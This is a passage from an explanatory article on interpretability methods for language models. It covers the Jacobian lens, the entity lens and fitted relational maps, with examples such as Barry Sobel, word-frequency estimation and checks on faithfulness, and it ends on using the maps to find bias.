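Readouts such as the Jacobian lens may miss stored facts. Anthropic reports that Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers stopped it from using the patterns that this lens identifies. A fact about Bill Bradley might therefore affect the model's answer without appearing in the lens's output, whereas a fitted map is used to look for that specific fact.

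Rohweder and colleagues built a version between the two, the entity lens, which averages Jacobians over things of one type in the prompt "X is known for". One can use it to check whom the model associates with a name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. The choice of comparison examples matters if one subtracts what they have in common. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 to 665 when all eight comparison people also spoke French. Without the subtraction, the median rank was 55 with the same eight people.

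### Access, cost and coverage

The regression that Merullo and colleagues trained to estimate word frequencies could be useful for models whose weights are public but whose training text is not. For example, the quality of the map from John Lennon to the Beatles can help estimate how common both names were in the training text. These estimates are approximate, but much better than those based on the model's accuracy and probabilities alone.

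These methods all require access to the model's internals. Estimating a map takes hidden vectors and derivatives, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Each relation also needs its own prompt, examples and map, so someone searching for unexpected facts would have to guess the relevant relations in advance.

The fitted map's answers may still differ from the model's, so a user has to measure the map's faithfulness before relying on it. For example, an attribute lens for CEOs would display an answer for every company, even though the map's answer almost never matches GPT-J's.

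Hernandez and colleagues also suggested using the maps to find and reduce bias, such as a model's association of doctors with men. They cautioned that changing a representation might leave the underlying bias uncorrected.
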